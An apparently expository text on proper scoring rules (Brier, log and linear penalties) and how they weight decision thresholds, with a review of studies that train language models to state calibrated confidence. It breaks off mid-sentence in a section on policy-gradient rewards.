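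By the detective's own credences, finding out whether Harry did it still lowers her expected Brier penalty, from 0.61 to 0.21. Lewis and Fallis accept this but argue that a measure of accuracy should also give the right result in the case that actually occurred. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, agrees on this point but rejects their conclusion. For training, however, the expected penalty is what matters. If credences are calibrated, then across many such cases Tom is guilty in only a quarter of those where the evidence clears Harry. The penalty rises when Tom is guilty, but by far less than it falls when Dick is guilty (from 0.53 to 0.125). The objection therefore counts against the Brier score as a definition of accuracy but not as an incentive.

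Dunn's own defence begins with a case in which true evidence misleads. Three statements, A, B and C, are all true. Someone gives a credence of 0.8 to "B and C but not A" and 0.19 to "A but neither B nor C", and divides the remaining 0.01 among the other combinations. When he learns that A is true, his credence in A rises from 0.2 to 1, but his credences in B and in C each fall from about 0.81 to 0.03. Dunn calls this a bad trade. The Brier penalty over the possible combinations rises, as he thinks it should, but the log loss falls, because the credence that all three statements are true has grown from 0.003 to 0.016. Lewis and Fallis reply that Dunn has confused accuracy with closeness to the truth, and that their murder case avoids the problem because Dick is no closer to being Tom than Harry is.

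Dunn also argues that the murder case can count as a loss of accuracy, because a credence of 3/4 in one falsehood is a worse commitment than 3/7 in each of two. Lewis and Fallis grant that such concentration can do harm, but not enough to outweigh the elimination of a falsehood. The disagreement is over whether to compare credences by differences or by ratios. In one of their extreme cases, a credence in the truth rises from 0.001 to 0.002 while a credence in a falsehood rises from 0.4995 to 0.998. Measured by differences, almost all the movement is toward the falsehood. But both credences have doubled, so the ratio between them is unchanged, and the other falsehood has been eliminated. Lewis and Fallis prefer ratios. Log loss also depends on ratios, since it changes by the same amount whenever the credence in the truth doubles.

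Log loss has this advantage only when one applies it to the set of options as a whole. If each option is a separate yes-or-no question and the log losses are summed, Lewis and Fallis find the same fault. When credences of 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13, with the first option true, become 1/7, 6/7 and 0, the total log loss rises from 3.80 to 3.89. A model that states a separate confidence for each of several rival claims is in this position, so the elimination argument gives no reason to prefer log loss for it. (Dunn himself ends up supporting no particular penalty. He scores each statement separately under a proper rule and gives more weight to those that matter to the inquirer.)

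### Very small probabilities

The economist Reinhard Selten argued in 1998 that log loss is too sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If an event has a true chance of one in a thousand, a forecaster who says one in a million raises their expected log loss by 0.0059. Saying 55.4% for the toss of a fair coin raises it by the same amount. Under the quadratic penalty, the coin error raises the expected loss about 3,000 times as much as the rare-event error.

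At the limit, a single mistaken 0 makes the log loss infinite. If a forecaster makes 1,000 excellent forecasts but gives 0% to one event that happens, her average log loss is the same as that of someone who is certain and wrong every time. Her average quadratic penalty rises by only 0.001. The Bayesian reply is that a forecast of 0% claims the event is impossible, so its occurrence refutes the forecaster's account of the world, and no later success can repair that. This reply is convincing for a theory that really does rule the event out. It is much less so for a system that writes "0%" because it rounds to whole numbers and its actual estimate was 0.4%. (Clipping, which forces stated probabilities away from 0 and 1 before scoring, avoids the infinite penalty.)

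The infinite penalty also means that a report very close to the true probabilities can do worse than one far from them. Suppose three options have true probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. A report of 50%, 50% and 0% is only slightly off, but its expected log loss is infinite. A nearly uniform report of 34%, 33% and 33% has a finite expected loss. According to Bickel, Friedman proposed in 1979 that a good rule should reward closeness to the true probabilities, as measured by a distance, and showed that the quadratic and spherical rules do. Nau objected in 1985 that this requirement is hard to justify.

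Selten's formal argument for the quadratic rule rests on a symmetry condition he called neutrality, which requires that stating q when the truth is p add as much to the expected penalty as stating p when the truth is q. As Bickel reports, Selten proved that only the quadratic rule satisfies this condition, and Savage had shown the same for yes-or-no events in 1971. The condition has some appeal for comparing two theories, since the penalty for believing the wrong one then does not depend on which is wrong. Log loss does not satisfy it, since stating 99.9% when the truth is 99% adds 0.0141 to the expected penalty, while stating 99% when the truth is 99.9% adds 0.0067.

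That asymmetry may be an advantage. A user who relies on the overstated 99.9% will meet ten times as many errors as she expects, while one who relies on the understated 99% will meet a tenth as many. If unexpected errors do more harm than unnecessary caution, the penalty should be larger for overstating confidence than for understating it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* presents two sets of conditions from 2010 that single out the Brier score, one by Leitgeb and Pettigrew and the other by D'Agostino and Sinigaglia. Pettigrew later argued for the score from symmetry. He takes inaccuracy to be the distance between a person's credences and the ideal ones, which are 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood. People have no intuition about whether to measure that distance from the credences to the ideal or the other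 way round, and Pettigrew infers that the direction makes no difference. Dunn answers that a lack of intuitions is not evidence of symmetry. He also thinks one direction corresponds to asking how well partial belief matches a world of plain truths and falsehoods, and the other to asking how well full belief would match a world of partial truths. Dunn's answer seems right, and it leaves symmetry as an optional assumption, much like locality.

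Forecasting platforms also use different rules. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Good Judgment Open, which is open to the public, uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, a similar platform, uses the log score. McCutcheon, who argues for log scoring, observes that many researchers implicitly accept several rules.

That attitude is reasonable if the right sensitivity depends on what people do with the forecasts. An insurer who believed the one-in-a-million forecast for a one-in-a-thousand risk would charge a thousandth of the fair premium. If she believed the 55.4% forecast for a fair coin, her price would be off by only 11%. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would make the same choice at either of the two tiny probabilities. Levinstein explains, drawing on a theorem by Schervish, that a proper penalty can represent the average loss from the decisions someone might base on a forecast.

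## How a penalty weights the decisions made from a forecast

People usually use a forecast to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to carry an umbrella or whether to send a model's answer to a customer without having someone check it first. A user's decision threshold, t, is the confidence above which she acts. A misstated probability harms her only if it puts her on the wrong side of t.

### One user with one threshold

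Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose grading language models the way such a user would. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

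This is positive exactly when p exceeds t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining above the threshold and a lower one below it. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 9 points at t = 0.9 and 99 points at t = 0.99. Ordinary accuracy grading, which rewards blind guessing, corresponds to t = 0. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

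The threshold can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but if a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and an error scores −L, the average scores are 0.206 − 0.768L and 0.160 − 0.208L, and o4-mini is ahead only when L is below 0.082. A penalty that low corresponds to users who would act on an answer with an 8% chance of being right.

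Kalai and colleagues also tested whether models adjust when the question states the threshold. In February 2026 they gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At 0.75 and 0.9 all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at 0.9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model gave were right.

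The same experiment shows how grading can affect which improvements developers adopt. In one safeguard, the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But it raised the model's score under a one-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52.

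Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold in their questions. They also say they deliberately simplified the possible answers to right, wrong or abstaining, which leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1843". When a model states its confidence, each user can compare it with her own threshold, so the threshold need not be known in advance. To train a model to state its confidence, a developer needs a penalty that covers many thresholds at once.

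### Averaging over users

Adding up the losses of different users requires a common unit. Suppose a user with threshold t loses t if she acts and the event doesn't happen, and loses 1 − t if she doesn't act and it does happen. Her expected losses from acting and not acting are t(1 − p) and (1 − t)p, which are equal at p = t, so t is her threshold. Let w(t) be the weight of the users with thresholds near t. It can be large because there are many of them or because each has a lot at stake.

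All of these users see the same stated confidence q. If the event happens, the losers are those with thresholds above q, who did not act. If it does not happen, the losers are those with thresholds below q, who did. Their total losses are

penalty if the event happens = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) w(t) dt

penalty if it does not = ∫ from 0 to q of t w(t) dt.

With a constant weight w(t) = 2, the two integrals equal (1 − q)² and q², which give the quadratic penalty. With w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)), the integrands simplify to 1/t and 1/(1 − t), so the integrals equal −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which give the log penalty.

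It is easy to see why every such penalty is proper. If q equals p, each user does what is best for her given the true probability. If q is higher than p, the users with thresholds between p and q act when they should not, and each loses t − p in expectation. The miscalibration cost is therefore

∫ from p to q of (t − p) w(t) dt,

which is never negative. It equals (q − p)² for the quadratic penalty and the Kullback-Leibler divergence for log loss. If every interval of thresholds has some weight, any misstatement misleads someone and the rule is strictly proper.

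The converse also holds, and one can check it for smooth rules with the convex curve G from the tangent construction. Raising q slightly changes the penalty at a rate of −(1 − q)G″(q) if the event happens and qG″(q) if it does not, where G″ is the rate at which the slope of the curve changes. The two integrals give the same rates if w = G″. Thresholds therefore have more weight where the curve bends more sharply, and no user has a threshold where the curve is straight. The zero-one score, whose curve is a V, has all its weight at the corner, t = 0.5.

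*A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) gives a way to compare forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems as special cases. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) restates the result in terms of classification. Every proper scoring rule is a mixture of cost-weighted misclassification losses, and a weight function specifies the mixture.

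No weighting of users produces the linear penalty. A penalty of 1 − q when the event happens requires w(t) = 1/(1 − t), and a penalty of q when it does not happen requires w(t) = 1/t. These two weightings agree only at t = 0.5, so the linear penalty would need one population of users for events that happen and another for events that do not.

### How much weight the extreme thresholds get

The total weight of log loss between two thresholds is the difference in their log odds, where the log odds of a threshold t are ln(t/(1 − t)). Without clipping, the total over all thresholds is infinite. If stated confidence is clipped to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, the total is 2 ln 999, or 13.8. Thresholds above 0.99 account for ln 999 − ln 99 = 2.3 of this, or 17%, compared with only 1% of the weight under the quadratic penalty.

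| Thresholds | Quadratic | Log, clipped to 0.001–0.999 | Log, clipped to 0.000001–0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 1% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 9% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 80% | 32% | 16% |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 9% | 17% | 9% |
| Above 0.99 | 1% | 17% | 33% |

Training with the quadratic penalty mostly serves users who act at moderate confidence and gives little weight to those who act only above 99%. Log loss gives such users far more weight. How much more depends on the clipping range, which developers may regard as a technical detail, because clipping in effect leaves out every user whose threshold is outside that range.

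The weighting also depends on the unit of loss. In the scheme of Kalai and colleagues, a right answer is always worth 1 point and the penalty for a wrong one grows without limit as t approaches 1, so a user at t = 0.99 has 100 times the stake that she has in the units used here. Tan and colleagues define a general reward by averaging these original scores with any weight function. With an even weight, the average is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which has no lower limit and so differs from the quadratic reward. In the units used here, this reward has a weight of 1/(1 − t), which rises as t approaches 1. A plan to "treat all thresholds equally" must therefore also specify how much each user has at stake.

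Tan and colleagues classify rewards by how the weight changes with the threshold t. If the weight rises with t, overstating a probability is penalized more than understating it by the same amount, because the users misled by an overstatement have higher thresholds and hence more weight. They call this an underconfidence bias. One of their families has, up to a constant, a weight of 1/(1 + k(1 − t)), so with k = 4 the weight is five times as large near t = 1 as near t = 0. A mirror-image family, with weight 1/(1 + kt), penalizes understatement more. The quadratic penalty has neither bias. The true probability is the best report under all of these rewards, so the bias can matter only when the model fails to report it.

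### Rules for known thresholds

A developer who knows roughly which thresholds users have can choose the weight first and calculate the penalty from it. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0.8 and 0.95. Setting w(t) = 2 inside that range and 0 outside is equivalent to clamping q to the range and then applying the quadratic penalty, up to constants that depend on the outcome. This rule is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 30%, stating 70% gets the same penalty as stating 30%, because no user would act on either.

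Buja and colleagues proposed a smoother family with two adjustable numbers, α and β, and the weight

w(t) = t^(α−1) · (1 − t)^(β−1).

Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (2013), explain how to set α and β. The ratio α/(α + β) should equal the user's threshold, which is the loss from a false alarm when that loss and the loss from a miss are scaled to add up to 1. Larger values of α and β in the same ratio concentrate the weight around that threshold. Setting both to 0 gives log loss, and setting both to 1 gives the quadratic penalty, apart from a constant factor.

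For a threshold of about 0.9, one choice is α = 9 and β = 1. After multiplication by 90, the penalty at stated confidence q is 1 − 10q⁹ + 9q¹⁰ if the event happens and 9q¹⁰ if it does not. If the event does not happen, the penalty is 0.009 at a stated confidence of 50%, 3.1 at 90% and 8.1 at 99%. About 87% of the weight is on thresholds above 0.8, compared with 20% for the quadratic penalty. This rule penalizes confident errors heavily, but the penalty never exceeds 9, whereas log loss has no upper limit.

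Concentrating the weight near one threshold weakens the incentive to be accurate elsewhere. Merkle and Steyvers note that under a rule with α = 30 and β = 90, which is aimed at a threshold of 0.25, a forecaster who always says 85% and one who always says 50% get practically equal scores. Such a rule is strictly proper in theory but "practically non-strict". Used in training, it would give almost no incentive to correct an 85% that should be 50%. This is harmless while the threshold stays near 0.25, but becomes a problem if someone later uses the forecasts for a decision with a different threshold.

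The choice of penalty can change which forecaster ranks first. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten members of the public who had all forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between their rankings under the quadratic and log penalties was only 0.15, compared with the 0.991 that Bickel found for total exam marks. One forecaster came third under the quadratic penalty and last under log loss, because some of his extreme forecasts were wrong. The forecaster who came first under a rule with α = 9 and β = 3, which emphasizes high probabilities, came sixth under the quadratic penalty. With so few people and events, a few outcomes could account for much of this variation, and Merkle and Steyvers caution that correlations may vary less in larger groups.

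### When log loss is the actual cost

For someone who repeatedly bets a share of her wealth, log loss is exactly the right penalty. Suppose a market sells a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens for a price of m, and one that pays $1 if it does not for 1 − m. In each round she divides all her money between the two, spending a share q on the first kind and 1 − q on the second. (This includes smaller bets, because dividing the money in proportion to the prices returns exactly what she spent.) If the event happens her wealth is multiplied by q/m, and otherwise by (1 − q)/(1 − m). The logarithm of her wealth therefore grows by

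(log loss of the market price) − (her own log loss).

The bettor's expected growth is highest when q equals p, and any misstatement reduces it by exactly the expected log loss that miscalibration adds. Gamblers call this strategy Kelly betting. Merkle and Steyvers mention it as the argument for the log score's sensitivity to extreme errors, since the score corresponds to a bettor who values the logarithm of her wealth.

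The results below are for 100 rounds in which the event happens 75 times, with a market price of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.75.

| Share of wealth bet on the event | Average growth in log wealth per round | Final wealth per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.131 | about $480,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.038 | about $47 |
| 0.95 | −0.094 | less than a hundredth of a cent |
| 1 | minus infinity | 0 |

The bettor who stakes 95% of her money is nearly ruined, even though she is right that the event is more likely than the market odds imply. The one who stakes everything is bankrupt after her first loss, which is what the infinite penalty for mistaken certainty represents here.

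Proportional betting also explains the weight of 1/(t(1 − t)). If the bettor has already put a share t on the event, moving another small amount d to that side raises her log wealth by d/t if the event happens and lowers it by d/(1 − t) if it does not. She faces the same decision as a user with threshold t whose stakes grow as t approaches 0 or 1. If she could buy only one ticket per round, at a price drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, her stakes would be the same at every price. Overstating p as q would then make her buy tickets priced between p and q at an average loss, and her expected profit would fall by (q − p)²/2, half of what the same error adds to the expected quadratic penalty.

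### When neither penalty is the actual cost

Many decisions have a single threshold and a limited loss. For example, a company might send a model's answer to the customer if the model's stated confidence exceeds 90% and otherwise pay for a human check. In the units above, sending a wrong answer costs 0.9 and checking a right one costs 0.1, and an error one day does not reduce what the company can stake the next. The table compares the company's expected loss from four misstatements of confidence with the two penalties for them.

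| True p | Stated q | Cost to the company | Quadratic cost | Log cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.999999 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.492 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.337 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.0225 | 0.140 |
| 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |

Log loss penalizes the first misstatement most, and the quadratic penalty penalizes the second most. Neither misstatement changes what the company does, since it would send the first answer and have a human check the second either way. Only the last two misstatements harm the company.

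Medical researchers have made a similar complaint about the quadratic penalty. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) cites an argument by Assel and colleagues that the Brier score does not reflect clinical usefulness when the threshold matters. The usual alternative, decision curve analysis, evaluates outcomes separately at each threshold instead of averaging across thresholds. The 2025 paper shows that rescaling the decision curve can make its weighted average equal the Brier score or the log loss. The two approaches therefore use the same information, and the complaint is about averaging over thresholds that no doctor would use.

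For evaluation, someone with one known threshold should count the losses at that threshold. In training, however, a single-threshold penalty stays the same when the stated confidence q moves from 50% to 85% without crossing the threshold, so it gives a model far from the threshold no indication of which way to move. This is a practical reason to train on a broad range of thresholds even when only one matters.

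### Training a language model on many thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They started from the scoring scheme in an earlier version of Kalai's work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025).

In Wu and colleagues' first attempt, each training question came with a threshold t drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The prompt explained the scoring, and the model received 1 for a right answer, 0 for refusing and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. It learned to refuse more often, but the threshold had little effect on its answers. It refused too many questions even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at t = 1. The ratio of right to wrong answers did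 not rise with the threshold. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise from drawing thresholds at random. The scale of the penalties may also have contributed, since the penalty is above 99 points on about one question in a hundred and its average over all thresholds is infinite.

Their second design removes both features. The model always answers and also writes a confidence q. The training program treats users with thresholds up to q as accepting the answer and counts it as an abstention for the rest. The scores are bounded, with 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention, where t is the user's threshold. This scoring leaves each user's threshold unchanged but multiplies her stake by 2(1 − t), which cancels the growth of the original penalty.

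With thresholds spread evenly, the average for a wrong answer is −q from the users who accept it, plus q − q² from those who do not, which makes −q². For a right answer it is q + (q − q²) = 2q − q². Both cases fit the formula

reward = y − (y − q)²,

which is the correctness reward minus the quadratic penalty. The correctness reward appears without anyone adding it, because every user prefers a right answer to an abstention.

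For the log-type reward, Wu and colleagues weighted thresholds by 1/(t(1 − t)) between a small number ε and 1 − ε. After clipping q to the same range, the average is

ln(q/ε) / ln((1 − ε)/ε) for a right answer

ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε) for a wrong one.

A right answer earns between 0 and 1, and a wrong one between 0 and −1. Putting log loss on this scale makes it milder than the quadratic reward over most of the range. With ε = 0.001, for example, a wrong answer stated with 90% confidence receives −0.33 under the log-type reward and −0.81 under the quadratic one. At 99% the values are −0.67 and −0.98, and only at 99.9% are they about equal. The log-type reward still distinguishes more sharply between 99% and 99.9%.

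Wu and colleagues trained the models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Each cell below gives the 2024 result, then the 2025 result. The calibration error is a smoothed version of ECE that does not group the cases.

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC | Gain in right-to-wrong ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic reward | 0.032, 0.077 | 0.96, 0.95 | 1.15, 1.10 | 76%, 62% |
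| Log-type reward | 0.075, 0.084 | 0.89, 0.90 | 1.32, 1.35 | 70%, 64% |
| Correctness reward only | 0.223, 0.301 | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.21, 0.21 | 71%, 61% |
| No further training | 0.330, 0.450 | 0.79, 0.84 | 0.18, 0.15 | 59%, 47% |

Both rewards greatly improved calibration compared with correctness training, with no clear loss of accuracy. The quadratic reward gave better calibration, while the log-type reward gave a larger gain. Wu and colleagues conclude that the log-type reward reduces wrong answers most for users with strict thresholds.

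The gain does not support that conclusion well. It is the logarithm of the ratio between right answers per wrong answer, averaged evenly over all thresholds, and the same figure when the model answers everything. An answer with confidence q reaches a share q of the evenly spread users, so the gain equals the logarithm of the ratio of average confidence in right answers to average confidence in wrong ones. A gain of 1.32 means that average confidence was about 3.7 times as high in right answers as in wrong ones. The gain gives strict users no extra weight, and it rewards exaggerated confidence. The calibrated system from the first section, which states 95% or 45%, has a gain of 0.49. If it states 100% or 0% instead, its gain rises to 1.85 even though its calibration gets worse.

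The comparison is also confounded because Wu and colleagues trained the two models with different algorithms. They trained the quadratic-reward model with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a second network learns to predict the reward. They used GRPO for the log-type reward because they found training more stable with it, but GRPO can itself distort stated probabilities. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems, the model trained on the log-type reward had a worse log loss (0.72) than the one trained on the quadratic reward (0.53). If the choice of reward were the main difference between the two models, one would expect the model trained on the log-type reward to have the better log loss.

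The best-calibrated confidence on BeyondAIME came from PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict the correctness reward under a squared-error loss. Its calibration error was 0.061, compared with 0.177 for the confidence the model wrote under the quadratic reward, and its log loss was 0.44. Both penalties weight all decision thresholds evenly, so the weighting cannot explain the difference. The training method may explain it, since the critic learns from the gradient of its loss, while the model learns to write its confidence by trial and error.

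Wu and colleagues also checked calibration by testing whether, at each threshold t, the share of correct answers was above t among accepted answers and below t among rejected ones. On BeyondAIME, the critic and the model trained on the quadratic reward nearly met both conditions. For the untrained model and several larger commercial ones, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell below t at strict thresholds, where users most need accepted answers to be reliable.

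In a further experiment, the model gave a separate confidence for each step of its solution, although the training data showed only whether the final answer was right. One version applied the quadratic reward to the product of the step confidences. If a wrong ten-step solution has 80% confidence on every step, the product is 11%, which is reasonable for the whole solution, but each step still looks fairly safe to a reader. Another version used the lowest step confidence, which encourages the model to single out its weakest step. With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, this version had a calibration error of 0.258 on BeyondAIME steps, compared with 0.311 for the product and 0.456 without training.

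Calibration carried over only partly from mathematics to factual questions. On SimpleQA, training on mathematics with the quadratic reward reduced the model's calibration error from 0.82 to 0.46, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.45. But the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so it could have brought the error close to zero by stating 6% confidence every time. The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is better evidence that it learned something general about recognizing its own mistakes. The critic's calibration error on the same questions was 0.67, so its advantage in mathematics did not carry over.

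## How a penalty becomes a training signal

When a penalty is used as a differentiated loss, the algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the penalty's slope with respect to that weight, so the penalty's size does not matter. If the penalty is instead used as a reward for a written confidence, training depends on how the rewards compare across the numbers the model happens to write. The same penalty can therefore train a network quickly, slowly or wrongly, depending on the procedure.

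### The slope of each penalty

The last step of a network that predicts a yes-or-no event usually takes a raw number z and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The raw number z is the log odds of q, so q is 0.5 at z = 0 and 0.99 at z = 4.6. The slope of the sigmoid is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and almost zero when q is near 0 or 1. The slope of a penalty with respect to z is its slope with respect to q multiplied by q(1 − q).

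For the log loss, the slope with respect to q is −1/q if the event happens and 1/(1 − q) if it does not. Multiplying by q(1 − q) gives q − 1 and q, so the slope is q − y in both cases. The quadratic penalty's slope is 2(q − y)q(1 − q). The linear penalty's slope is −q(1 − q) if the event happens and q(1 − q) if it does not. The table gives the slopes when the event does not happen.

| Stated confidence in a wrong prediction | Log | Quadratic | Linear |
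|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The quadratic and linear penalties are largest for the most confident errors but correct them very weakly. At high confidence the sigmoid is nearly flat, so a small change in its input z hardly changes the stated confidence q, and a bounded penalty does not make up for this. The log penalty does, because its slope in q grows as fast as the sigmoid flattens. Under the quadratic penalty, the correction for a wrong answer is strongest at a stated confidence of 2/3 and weakens above that.

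Suppose a network gives a 99% probability to an event that never happens, and each training step lowers z by a tenth of the penalty's slope. The network reaches 50% after about 56 steps under the log penalty, 580 under the quadratic penalty and 1,080 under the linear penalty. If it starts at 99.9%, it takes about 79, 5,100 and 10,100 steps, respectively.

Larger steps would not solve this problem, because they would apply to every case in the batch. Under the quadratic penalty, a wrong prediction at 60% has about 15 times the slope of a wrong prediction at 99%, and changing the step size does not change that ratio.

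### Mislabelled cases

A strong response to confident errors is a disadvantage when some recorded outcomes are wrong. Suppose a network gives 99% to "cat" for a photograph of a cat mislabelled "dog". The training program receives q = 0.99 and y = 0, the same values as for a real confident error. Under the log loss, the gradient with respect to z is 1.65 times as large for this photograph as for a real error at 60%. Under the quadratic penalty, it is about a fifteenth as large.

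The quadratic penalty does not recover the true labels. If the network cannot tell a group of photographs apart and 1% of them carry the wrong label, the best report is 99% under either the log or the quadratic penalty. The two penalties differ in how much a few wrong labels disturb what the network learns from other cases.

In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a network that sorts court documents and trains on the sum of the log and quadratic penalties. They argue that the log penalty corrects confident mistakes strongly, while the bounded quadratic penalty keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. They give this as a reason for their design but do not measure the effect. The slopes suggest that the effect is modest. With the two penalties defined as they are here and weighted equally, the slope of the sum is 1.01 for an error at 99% and 0.89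 for one at 60%, so the mislabelled photograph still produces a stronger correction than the ordinary error. A developer who expects many wrong labels would have to give the log penalty less weight.

### Differentiating through the confidence tokens

Before a language model draws its written confidence, it computes a probability for every number it could write. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the quadratic penalty to those probabilities. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". The training program then reads the model's probabilities for the 101 tokens (text fragments) from 0 to 100 and rescales them to add up to 1. If π(c) is the resulting probability of writing the confidence c, the loss is

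Σ π(c) · (y − c)²,

which is the average quadratic penalty over all the numbers the model might write. Because every π(c) is a smooth function of the weights, the program can differentiate this loss.

The slope of the average penalty with respect to the raw score of a number c is π(c) times the difference between that number's penalty and the average. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model would write 99% with probability 0.9, 80% with probability 0.09 and 5% with probability 0.01. The quadratic penalties are 0.98, 0.64 and 0.0025, with an average of 0.94, so the slopes are 0.036, −0.027 and −0.009. Training lowers the score of 99% and raises the other two. Although 5% has by far the lowest penalty, its score rises only a third as much as that of 80%, because the model rarely writes it.

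Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.667, the number is 67.

Three open-weight models were trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, and tested on it and four other sets.

| Model | ECE on HotpotQA, before and after | Average ECE, before and after | Average AUROC, before and after |
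|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480, 0.041 | 0.277, 0.108 | 0.59, 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631, 0.421 | 0.378, 0.287 | 0.62, 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677, 0.103 | 0.439, 0.188 | 0.52, 0.68 |

Training used only 2,000 questions, with one answer each, and took four minutes on four graphics processors. SaySelf, an earlier method that estimates confidence from 100 sampled answers per question, took two hours and gave Llama an average ECE of 0.249. Llama trained with the newer method could also rate answers from GPT-4o, a larger model whose weights are not public. Its average ECE on those answers was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence.

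Qwen improved much less. Its ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.421, although the model could have brought this close to zero by stating its overall accuracy every time, so training must have stopped far from the lowest possible loss. A proper loss determines where the minimum is, but training may not reach it. Li and colleagues note that the result also depends on the data, the architecture and the optimization. Numbers that the model seldom writes become more likely only slowly during training, which may have contributed.

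### Learning from sampled numbers

The loss in ConfTuner trains only the choice of the number. If a model first reasons in writing about how sure it is, a developer may want to reinforce the reasoning that led to a good number, and this requires reinforcement learning. The standard method is the policy gradient, which Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, set out for language models. It repeats four steps:

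1. The model writes a response that includes a stated confidence, drawn according to its own probabilities.
2. A program checks the outcome and computes the reward r.
3. The program subtracts a baseline b, an estimate of the reward the model usually earns on that question.
4. The algorithm changes the weights along the slope of the logarithm of the response's probability, multiplied by r − b.

Training makes a response more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. Averaged over many draws, the raw score of a number c changes in proportion to π(c) times the amount by which c's expected reward exceeds the average expected reward. With a quadratic reward, this is the slope that Li and colleagues compute, with the sign reversed. So for the choice of the number, the policy gradient uses sampling to estimate what ConfTuner calculates exactly.

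Training rewards only the numbers that the model writes, so it can miss the best number if the model rarely writes it. If the model writes 60% in one of every 10,000 responses on average, and training samples 8,000 responses, there is a 45% chance that 60% never appears. Its probability may still change, because all the numbers depend on the same weights and because lowering the probability of one number raises the probability of others. But these changes do not depend on whether 60% would have been a good report. Developers often add a small bonus for varied output so that rare numbers keep appearing.

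The log reward also makes the updates more erratic while a model is overconfident. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time but states 99.9%. Under the log reward, correct responses earn −0.001 and wrong ones earn −6.9, so the standard deviation is 2.1, compared with 0.3 under the quadratic reward. A batch of eight such responses has a 43% chance of containing no error, and then nothing in it indicates that 99.9% is too high. When an error does occur, its penalty is far larger than those for all the correct responses in the batch combined.

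A larger variance does not always mean that a model needs more data, because the average difference in reward between good and bad reports is larger too. Suppose the true chance of being right is 99%, and training compares two stated confidences on the same outcomes. Under the log reward, it takes about 1,070 questions for the average advantage of 99% over 99.9% to reach twice its standard error, compared with 1,960 under the quadratic reward. For 99% over 90%, it takes about 45 questions under the log reward and 20 under the quadratic. Near certainty, the log reward therefore needs fewer questions than the quadratic to reveal overstatement, but more to reveal understatement.

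### A reward with the slope of the quadratic penalty

Sometimes the probability being scored is the one with which the model makes its choice. Suppose a network routes a document to one of several offices. It assigns a probability q_a to each office a and draws one at random with these probabilities, and the feedback shows only whether that office was the right one. Antunes and colleagues discuss a reward for this case that they found in an open-source project. It equals c_a − q_a, where c_a is 1 if the chosen office was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the network chooses an office to which it gave 70%, it earns 0.3 when right and −0.7 when wrong.

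The policy gradient multiplies this reward by the slope of ln q_a. The average update over all possible choices is
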